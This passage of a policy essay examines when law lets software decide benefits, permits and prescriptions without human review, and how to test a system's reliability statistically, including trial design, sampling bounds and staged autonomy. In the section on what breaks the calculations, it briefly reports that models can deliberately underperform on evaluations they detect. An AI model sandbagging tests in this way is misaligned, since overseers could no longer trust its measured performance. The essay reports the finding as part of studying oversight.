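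On that reading, neither reviewing decisions after they take effect nor reviewing a sample of them counts as human involvement. If the permit office stops reading drafts and instead checks one refusal in twenty after sending them all, every refusal becomes an automated decision, including the ones it checks, and every recipient gains the four safeguards. But an applicant whose file an officer did read has no right under these articles to ask for human intervention, even if the officer read it badly.

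The test also concerns the reviewer's authority and opportunity, not her results. An officer who considers each file and may change the outcome is still involved, even if she overturns as many correct decisions as wrong ones. The ICO has opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which may make the standard more precise. In the accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

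### Where the rules leave no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act fully automatically if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, as when an official "may" waive a fine. A margin of judgement is room to decide whether a condition is met, as when examiners assess a candidate's performance and the courts largely defer to them.

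Where a law uses the word "may", the German rule leaves the choice to a person, so the test preserves the freedom not to use a power.

But a decision without discretion can still be very hard. A German official who finds that an asylum seeker meets the legal definition of a refugee must grant protection, and the courts can review that finding in full. The official therefore has no discretion and generally no margin of judgement, but may still have to decide whether a story of persecution is true. Section 35a keeps software from deciding such claims mainly through its other condition, that a legal provision must permit automation. Likewise, nobody had discretion over whether a weekend counted in Monsalvo's 60-day deadline, and the Board still got the answer wrong.

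Finland's 2023 rules tie the limits on automation more closely to the task itself. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it calls for case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance under the applicable law. This excludes asylum interviews, because no one can write a rule for deciding whether to believe a witness. It also excludes a machine-learning system that derives its own criteria from past decisions, however well those criteria work.

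Finnish authorities must usually let individuals ask, free of charge, for an automated decision to be reconsidered. Related rules on information management require the authority to document the process, control its quality and formally decide to put it into use. Under Finnish law, a city could let ordinary code grant permits to residents with matching addresses, but it could not use a language model to decide who deserves one.

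### Tiers by impact

Canada's federal government allows more automation where a decision can do less harm. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not provinces or private companies. Before a department uses a system, it completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. These range from Level I, where effects tend to be brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual.

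Systems at Levels I and II may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision. Software can therefore make a complicated judgement with small consequences, while an official may have to make a decision that rests on a simple calculation but could leave someone without her home. German law could require an official in the first case and allow software to decide in the second.

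The level is assigned to the whole system, so it reflects what usually happens. The effects of a late benefit payment are reversible for most people, who borrow from a relative or delay a bill, but a tenant whose landlord is already in court may be evicted before the correction arrives. A department can exclude cases with a pending eviction from the system's scope so that the level describes the remaining cases more accurately.

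### The "narrow procedural task" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to using the word "narrow" as a legal test. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who gets essential public benefits, evaluating creditworthiness and examining asylum claims. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also perform one of four kinds of task, such as a "narrow procedural task" or one that only prepares for an assessment.

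The Act's recitals give examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. These are all clerical steps that come before a decision. A program that grants housing benefit to one well-defined group may be narrow in the ordinary sense, but the exemption doesn't cover it because it determines the outcome. The exemption also never covers a listed system that profiles people.

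Even the recitals' own examples of procedural tasks can fall outside the exemption. Sorting benefit claims into "complete" and "incomplete" materially influences the outcome if staff never look at the incomplete pile, as with the permit applications that no officer opened. Under the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, the sorting would probably also be an automated decision. Whether the task is procedural therefore depends on what staff do with the piles, which the company that sells the software may not know.

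That company nevertheless makes the initial assessment. It must document why its system is exempt and register it in an EU database. De Smedt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the spring agreement to amend the Act reinstated this registration duty, so outsiders can at least see which companies have claimed the exemption. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by February 2026, but Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* still described them as forthcoming on 7 May.

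A system that stays in the high-risk class must meet Article 14, on human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that those who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The deploying organisation must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. Article 14 does not require a human to approve each decision, except that for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally verify a result before anyone acts on it. For benefits decisions, control over the system as a whole could satisfy the article if the overseers have real power to intervene.

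These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending agreement moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Until the duties start, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main general limit on European offices automating decisions about people.

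### When only refusals need a person

Grant-only automation lets a system decide in a person's favour and sends every refusal to a human. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies it to health insurance. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the patient's clinical history and the treating provider's recommendation. Read strictly, that rule would require a clinician for approvals too. But the statute expressly bars software only from decisions that go against the patient, and it is usually read as allowing software to approve care by itself.

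Canada's immigration department has used a similar arrangement for visitor visas since 2018. Software can approve the eligibility part of a straightforward application, but it cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks every applicant for problems such as a criminal record.

A wrongful refusal harms one person, who may lack the money or confidence to fight it, while a wrongful grant usually costs a public budget or an insurer, which can absorb the loss and audit for it. Someone wrongly refused at least has a reason to complain, but hardly anyone appeals against money she should not have received. An office that automates grants therefore has to check a sample of them, because complaints will reveal few of the errors.

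Grant-only automation also directs reviewers to the decisions where they are most useful. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claimants are eligible, and a program wrongly refuses 18 of them and wrongly grants 10 of the other 100 claims. A reviewer then checks the 108 refusals, of which one in six is wrong. If she catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions, she leaves nine wrongful refusals and adds about two wrongful grants, so total errors fall from 28 to about 21. If she reviewed all 1,000 claims, total errors would rise from 28 to about 33, because she would also wrongly overturn some of the correct grants.

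These figures depend on her judging the refusals with an open mind. Under a grant-only rule, she knows that the program declined to approve every file on her desk. Automation bias may lead her to confirm refusals that she would have questioned in a mixed pile. The office could add some files that the program would have granted, without telling her which they are.

Granting a request can also cause harm. Once all forty parking spaces on the street have been granted, the next resident can't get one. A patient whose prescription is renewed may have developed a condition that makes the drug dangerous, and a tenant who receives too much benefit may have to repay the excess after she has spent it. Delay can also have the same effect as refusal. If the officers' queue grows to three months, people in it go without for three months, which is presumably why SB 1120 covers delay as well as denial.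 Those who wait will tend to be people with irregular incomes or recent moves, because their records are the hardest to confirm.

Other laws contain a weaker form of the same asymmetry. Finland does not require a route to reconsideration when an automated decision gives the person what she asked for and affects nobody else. The UK's separate data protection rules for the police count a legal effect only if it is adverse. For everyone else, both the UK and the EU count any legal effect, so an automatic grant needs the same legal basis as an automatic refusal.

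### One housing-benefit claim

Suppose a tenant claims housing benefit. The tax office confirms her income, her landlord confirms the rent, and the population register shows who lives with her. She meets every fixed criterion, and a formula gives the amount. The table applies each test separately, as if she had claimed in a place where that test is the law.

| Test | Software grants her claim | Software refuses a similar claim |
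|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed if a law authorises it, with access to a human | Allowed on the same terms |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Allowed with the four safeguards | Allowed on the same terms |
| Germany, section 35a | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Allowed on the same terms |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Allowed under rules that people wrote | Allowed if she can also have it reconsidered free of charge |
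| Canada, Directive | Allowed at Levels I and II | Allowed at the same levels |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Allowed with trained people overseeing the system | Allowed on the same terms |
| Grant-only rule | Allowed | A person must decide |

The grant can pass every test, though the office may need a law authorizing it. In Germany, housing benefit falls under the Social Code, so the Code's own provision applies rather than section 35a. That provision allows full automation if nothing gives reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also obliges the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss.

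The rules lead to different results when a claimant's circumstances have changed. Suppose the tenant lost her job last month, and the program refuses her claim because the tax office's records still show her old salary. A grant-only rule would have required an official to review the case before refusing it. Under the GDPR and the UK rules, the refusal takes effect and she has to object. Under German law, the authority must take the job loss into account if she mentioned it in her claim.

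If she also claims a supplement for a disability, the office has to process health data. The UK's general permission then becomes almost as restrictive as the EU's prohibition, even though the calculation hardly changes. Unless she has given explicit consent, the office needs both a law and a substantial public interest to automate the decision. If her rent is instead slightly above the limit and the office may make an exception for hardship, section 35a and the Finnish rules require an official to make that choice, while the Canadian level might not change.

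The type of software matters only under some of the tests. A program that follows fixed rules written by people isn't an AI system under the AI Act, so the Act's duties would not apply to it. A language model that reads her payslips and decides the claim would be high-risk under the Act, and in Finland it could not legally make the decision. Article 22 applies equally to both kinds of software.

### Where proven reliability counts

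In these examples, the program's error rate never affected whether the law let it decide without a human. The laws classify decisions by subject, discretion, impact, data or direction (for or against the person), so an office can usually work out what the law allows before anyone has tested the system. Where the laws mention performance, they treat it as an additional duty. The CJEU requires measures against error as well as access to a human. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy and reliability, but the software may not deny care however well it performs. Finland's quality controls are likewise an additional duty.

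Some provisions of the AI Act could allow less human oversight. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An office that has shown errors to be rare can therefore argue for lighter oversight, such as checking a sample of decisions, but not for removing oversight entirely. The Commission may also add to or modify the conditions for exemption under Article 6(3) if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some systems listed as high-risk pose no significant risk. It could then exempt a whole class of systems from the high-risk rules, but an individual office cannot use this power.

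Canada's questionnaire offers a more direct way to relax human control. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets 15% off its raw impact score. That can move a borderline system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. But the points are for practices such as consulting experts, checking data for bias and keeping an audit trail. A department can earn them without showing that its system is usually right, and an excellent record doesn't earn the reduction by itself.

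Legislators have reasons to be wary of making the law depend on performance. A company that could remove its reviewers by reporting a low error rate would have a strong incentive to choose an easy test. The error rate can also go out of date when the model or the population changes, whereas a claimant can read a statute and see whether it covers her. The rules also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving people a hearing. These laws mostly regulate the replacement of whatever else a human secures (premise 4 of the argument for relaxing control) and leave the deploying organisation to judge whether the system does as well alone (premise 2).

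Neither section 35a nor California's rule makes human review depend on a system's error rate. An authority could satisfy section 35a with a badly tested program, since the section sets no maximum error rate, and the program's mistakes would emerge only as people objected to individual decisions. In California, a system that made fewer wrongful denials than any panel of physicians would still need a physician. Individual permissions, such as Utah's regulatory waivers and the English authorisation of an AI law firm, come closer to linking review to results. A general law that did so would have to set a maximum error rate and specify which cases to measure it on, who measures it and how long the result stays valid.

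## Showing that a system is reliable enough

The permit office needs evidence that its program does no worse alone than with a reviewer (premise 2), and that it is good enough for the decision at stake. Both require a standard of comparison, which the office should choose before testing.

### What to compare the system with

The city could require the program to make no errors at all, fewer errors than its average officer, fewer than its best officer, or no more than an officer and the program make working together. No officer would meet the first standard either. The average officer can be a low standard. About nine in ten of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better, so an algorithm can beat the average judge and still be worse than someone the court already employs. Comparing the program with the best officer makes sense only if she could take over the files,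 and she probably doesn't have time for all of them.

When deciding whether to stop human review, the right comparison is still between the program alone and the program with its actual reviewers working at their usual pace. AuntMinnie describes a Stockholm study of 55,581 women that also used actual practice as its baseline. The researchers compared AI alone, one radiologist with AI, and two radiologists with AI against two radiologists without AI, the European standard for reading mammograms. A finding that AI beat one radiologist would have been of little use to hospitals that rely on two.

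None of these comparisons determines how many errors are acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) treat this as a value judgement that a public authority should make before anyone measures the system. The authority would set a maximum failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, and a statistical test would then show whether the system meets it. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework, including the EU's AI Act, sets such a limit. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. If the council published its own limit for wrongful refusals before the program was tested, the office could not pick one that the program already met.

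A single limit on the error rate would not be enough, because an average can hide rare severe errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. A system that renews prescriptions needs one limit on how often it sends the wrong number of tablets and a far stricter one on how often it sends a drug that could kill the patient.

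### Agreement and correctness

Offices often measure the agreement rate, the share of a system's decisions that human reviewers also judge right, because they have reviewers available but no independent record of the right answers. This rate can understate or overstate the system's accuracy. Suppose the system and an officer each decide 95% of applications correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 90.5% of applications, because both are right on 90.25% and both are wrong on 0.25%. A system as accurate as the officer would therefore fail a test that required 95% agreement. If the system had learned to copy the officer's mistakes, they would agree on every application and both be wrong on 5% of them.

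An officer and a program are likely to make the same mistakes when they use the same source. If both consult a population register that doesn't yet show a woman's recent move, both will wrongly refuse her, and the office will count their agreement as a success.

Reviewers should decide each test case before they see the program's answer, since automation bias would otherwise raise the agreement rate. A senior officer can settle the disagreements. She should also check a sample of the agreements, which is the only way to find errors that the reviewer and the program both made. Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. For diagnoses, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests establishing it through a consensus of several experts, an additional laboratory test, or what later happens to the patient. A permit office could use a panel of officers, the applicant's lease, or the results of appeals,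 though appeals cover only people who complain.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the office now has 250 test cases with reliable answers, and the program gets all of them right. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

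(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For 250 cases without an error, the bound is about 1.2%, or 12 wrong decisions in every 1,000, so the clean record is much weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

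The office would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 decisions. At 1,000 applications a month, that would take two and a half years.

Only cases in which the error could have occurred count towards n. If 100 test cases include 10 applications that the program should refuse, and it refuses all 10, the true share of such applications that it wrongly grants could still be about 26%. The other 90 cases don't count because those applicants are entitled to a permit, so granting it would be correct.

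If the test does find errors, the result is a range. A program that agrees with reviewers on 95 of 100 cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%, so the test doesn't show whether it meets a 95% threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such results. In its example, an agent has to succeed 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the interval starts at 78.9%, so the agent neither passes nor fails. The office should decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive. The natural choice is to keep reviewing and collect more cases.

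According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the number of cases needed to distinguish an acceptable error rate from an unacceptable one grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Telling 2% from 2.5% therefore takes roughly four times as many cases as telling 2% from 3%.

The same arithmetic applies when officers review samples of decisions after the program goes live. If they check 100 of each month's 1,000 decisions and the true error rate is 0.5%, their chance of seeing any error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. In most months the sample will contain no errors, although about five people will have received a wrong decision. The officers would have to check about 600 decisions, or six months of samples, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

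### Errors too rare to test for

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test should change someone's mind. If a system's rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%, and it produces none in 520 tests, the odds that the rate is the lower one rise by a factor of nearly 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises those odds by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result that is strong evidence about common errors can therefore be almost worthless as evidence about rare ones.

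Testing becomes impractical when the allowed failure rate is very low. The 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Levy and Perl explain that aviation instead relies on a strict, traceable development process for software that behaves the same way every time. Language models offer no comparable assurance.

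Harder tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur considers a test that elicits the failure from a dangerous system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. Passing it once multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. With ordinary test prompts, the same shift would take about 4,400 passes in a row if dangerous systems failed 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. The permit office could write test applications from people who moved last week, which a program with a faulty address rule would nearly always refuse. These cases would show whether the fault exists, but not how many real applicants it affects.

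It is usually better to make the most severe errors impossible than to try to show that they are rare. If ordinary code outside the model blocks any drug on the patient's allergy list, an engineer can check that code instead of collecting 30,000 error-free prescriptions to show that the model avoids the listed drugs. The patient may still be prescribed a drug they are allergic to if the list is incomplete.

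### What breaks the calculations

All these calculations assume that the test cases are drawn independently from the cases the system will handle, and that the system does not change. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing these assumptions can substantially change what a certificate allows.

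The mix of test cases may differ from the mix of real applications. Suppose the office tests the system on 800 applications from long-standing residents and finds 4 errors, and on 200 from recent movers and finds 20. The overall error rate is 2.4%. If recent movers make up 40% of real applicants, the rate in use will be about 4.3%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting test results in this way when existing test cases do not match the expected conditions of use. Re-weighting cannot estimate the error rate for a group that the office never tested.

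A program's error rate may also be much higher for small groups than the overall rate suggests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, in drug safety, the 3/n rule applies to each subgroup separately. If a program handles 1,000 cases without an error, the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.3%, but if only 30 of those cases came from students, its error rate for students could still be almost 10%.

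People adapt to the program as well. Once a few residents discover that it accepts any lease in a certain format, others will submit leases in that format whether or not they live on the street. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* argues that a stricter test cannot constrain manipulation that begins after testing ends. Continued observation can constrain such manipulation, which is a reason to keep sampling even after an excellent test. The model may also behave differently when tested. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

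If the supplier updates the model, the test record describes only the old version.

The most serious problem for software is probably one flaw repeated across every case. Thirty officers applying the same rule will make different mistakes, and some will get it right, but a program that misreads the rule will misread it identically every time. If 30,000 test applications consist of 300 kinds of situation, and the program handles all applications of one kind alike, the office has in effect tested only 300 cases. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1%, a hundred times higher than a bound calculated from all 30,000 applications. And if the answer key contains the same misreading, as the immigration board's decisions did on weekend deadlines, testing more cases will not reveal it.

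### Whether an agent repeats itself

Unlike conventional software, AI agents often give different answers to the same file, so one correct decision does not guarantee that the next decision on that file will be correct. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. One simulated an airline's customer service and the other tested general assistance. Each model attempted every task five times. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. This equals one if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Newer models were much more accurate,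 but their overall reliability was only slightly better. Many models also gave different results when only the wording of the instructions changed. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Newer models still give inconsistent results on hard tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult work at a computer's command line. Depending on the model, 27% to 42% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in later runs. On a second benchmark, of long professional tasks, the share of tasks with unstable results ranged from 18% to 46% among five somewhat older models. These figures are rough. Repeating the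 second experiment with one model on a larger set of tasks gave a share of 25% instead of 46%.

Agents are more consistent on tasks well within their ability. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 ordinary desktop tasks five times each. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. An agent ought to be this consistent on a narrow, proven task, but agents can be inconsistent even on routine work. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), each model answered 42 questions three times by querying a database. Depending on the model, the three answers did not all agree for between 38% and 74% of the questions.

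An office cannot detect inconsistent decisions from its overall error rate. In *ComponentBench* (2026), one model passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed between pass and fail. A permit program with the same pattern would have a steady monthly error rate, but an applicant's result would depend partly on when the program processed her file.

A system can be consistently wrong, as Astra was when it failed the same six tasks every time. An office can identify consistent failures and remove those cases from the scope, but random failures are harder to exclude. The office could run the program three times on each file and send the file to an officer whenever the answers differ. If each run has an independent 5% chance of error on a yes-or-no decision, all three will agree on the wrong answer about once in 8,000 files. Officers would receive about 14% of the files,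 and the method would not catch consistent errors.

The remedy for inconsistency depends on its cause. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's approach. If a program sometimes decides that a student lives on a street and sometimes that they don't, the council may have failed to define "lives". *Making Agents More Consistent* turns the common version of a repeated task into a fixed script and leaves the rest to the model. The scripts gave the same output in all 456 repeated requests, which is another reason to let ordinary code handle renewals with a matching address.

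### From benchmark to randomised trial

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get, but they are also the least like an office's own work. Their answer keys can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of a benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A system can also be given a pass it didn't earn. Sediqin and colleagues checked whether each pass on Terminal-Bench survived regrading, came from work they could trace, matched the agent's own report and held up over five runs. Of 180 passes, 76 met all four conditions. An office can use benchmarks to reject a weak system, but a good score is a poor reason to stop having a person review the system's decisions.

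In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system produces a decision on each real case as it arrives, but nobody sees or acts on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in which NHS radiologists worked without seeing the output of software that flagged abnormal chest X-rays. This protects patients from the software's errors and keeps its output from influencing the radiologists' judgements. In the permit office, a silent trial would test the system on the current mix of applications and allow a blind comparison with officers' decisions. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, describes such tests as necessary because performance on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability in practice.

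But a silent program affects nobody, so nobody tries to exploit it or complains about its decisions. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a silent trial cannot directly show whether the system saves anyone time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare.

Staged deployment lets the system's decisions take effect while the organisation reduces review step by step, as Utah does with prescription renewals. The office then sees real complaints and real attempts at fraud, but it has no control group. If recorded errors fall after the officers stop reading every file, the system may have improved, the applications may have become easier, or the office may be finding fewer of the errors because fewer people are checking.

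In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases receive the reduced review, so any other differences between the two groups should even out. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists the kinds of evidence for medical AI in order. Developers test the system on past data, then on data from other places and times, then silently, without its output affecting care, and then with a few clinicians. A randomised trial comes next, followed by monitoring for as long as the system is in use.

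Few offices will run such a trial, partly because it needs so many applications. Suppose the city's reviewed decisions have a 2% error rate, and it wants to show that the error rate of unreviewed decisions is at most half a percentage point higher. Under the usual statistical conventions, it needs about 12,300 applications in each group. At 1,000 applications a month, filling both groups would take about two years. Several cities that used the same program under the same rules could share a trial.

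### Fewer readers for a mammogram

Researchers in Sweden have completed a trial of this kind on a task with much higher stakes. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the MASAI trial, which tested whether AI could safely reduce the radiologists' reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women at random to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help find suspicious areas.

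*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's initial safety check, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The detection rate was 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but it indicated that detection had not declined.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. It largely avoids the problem of agreement, because it doesn't depend on whether another radiologist would have read the image the same way. Measuring it took two years of follow-up.

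The trial of AI-supported screening was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the AI group could have at most 1.2 times the control group's rate of interval cancers. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval lies below 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

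Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The advantage held across age groups and breast densities. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening with AI caught 71.1% and double reading caught 60%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

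This is strong evidence, but the 20% margin still reflects a choice about how much harm is acceptable. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The absolute figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* are consistent with anything from 70 fewer to 28 more. Someone has to decide whether the smaller workload and better detection at screening justify that uncertainty.

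A radiologist also read every mammogram in the trial. The AI determined whether a second radiologist would read it too, so the result supports removing one of two reviewers, but not a sole reviewer. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women came closer to full automation. Its AI strategy classed low-risk examinations as normal without any human reading, which cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the Institut national du cancer. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. The same women's mammograms also went through standard double reading, so nobody's health depended on the AI alone.

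Software updates can also outpace careful trials. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 and finds that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share barely changed for interval cancers. In MASAI the top score triggered a second reading, so installing the update would change which women get a second reading, even though it looks like an improvement.

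### Computing how much review is enough

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to calculate how much review a system needs, given its measured competence. The framework separates raw competence, the share of decisions the system gets right before review, from delivered quality, the share that is right after review. An organisation that sees only delivered quality will overestimate its system, an effect Azevedo calls masking. In one example, raw competence is 67% and reviewers catch 70% of errors, so delivered quality is 90% and the system appears 35% better than it is. An office deciding whether to remove its reviewers should therefore record the system's decisions before reviewers correct them, and judge the system on those records.

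If s is raw competence, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and q the required quality, the smallest share of decisions that people must review is

r = (q − s) / ((1 − s)c).

In Azevedo's example, a system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors and the target is 80%, so they must review at least 85% of decisions. If the permit program is right 98% of the time and officers catch half of its errors, they must review half the files to reach a target of 98.5% and all of them to reach 99%. To reach 99.5%, they would have to review 150% of the files (r = 1.5), which is impossible. In that situation, Azevedo advises against delegating under the current design. If the system's own accuracy (s) already meets the target, the calculation requires no review (r = 0).

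The framework also estimates how long a system can run before someone must intervene, by dividing its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. In a reconstructed software-development workflow, 6.4 percentage points of spare quality and a decline of 1.2 points per period give about 5.3 periods. Azevedo's simulations show that this method overestimates the time by about 20%.

A further rule, for dividing work among kinds of task, is less convincing. It gives each kind a weight proportional to s√(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of cases the system gets right. Azevedo defines the weight as the share of that work the system may handle under oversight. If the rule is taken literally, tasks the system gets right 75% of the time receive the most weight, and tasks it gets right 99% of the time receive less than a third as much. The formula may be a reasonable guide to where reviewers'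 attention is most useful, but it is an odd way to decide what to delegate.

All of this rests on strong assumptions. The theory treats every decision as either right or wrong, so a fatal prescription counts the same as a misspelt name. It also assumes that reviewers catch a constant share of errors, that errors at different stages are independent, and that the system doesn't adapt to its reviewers. Azevedo tested the theory mainly on simulations built from the same assumptions, and says it has not been validated in production.

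For the permit office, the most damaging assumption is that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly overturn a share f of correct decisions, the minimum becomes

r = (q − s) / ((1 − s)c − sf),

and it gives a usable answer only above the break-even error rate for review. The program's 2% error rate is below that point for the officer who overturns 2% of correct decisions. Azevedo's formula would still have her read every file to raise quality from 98% to 99%, although doing so would lower it to about 97%.

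## Reducing human review in stages

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation reduces human review in stages as a system meets specified performance conditions. In the permit office, officers might read every draft until the program has handled 500 applications, then check every decision after it goes out, and eventually check one in ten. The office would move to the next stage only if errors had stayed below a limit it had set in advance.

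Bengio and colleagues support this approach in their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, writing that "if agents demonstrate reliability, approval requirements can be relaxed". They want agents to earn more autonomy rather than receive it by default. One reason to relax approval requirements is that people who face constant requests start approving them out of habit, as Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation. Anthropic has also found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often.

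Bengio and colleagues do not specify how reliable an agent has to be or who should judge its reliability, and they acknowledge that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. The US state of Utah lets companies test software that prescribes medicines, so it has had to settle such details in contracts.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can promise a company that the state will not enforce certain rules against it for a limited time. In October 2025, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed an agreement still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of existing prescriptions. It lasts 12 months and can be extended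 once, by up to a year. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it publicly in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It will not discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals the AI authorised, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never read it. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

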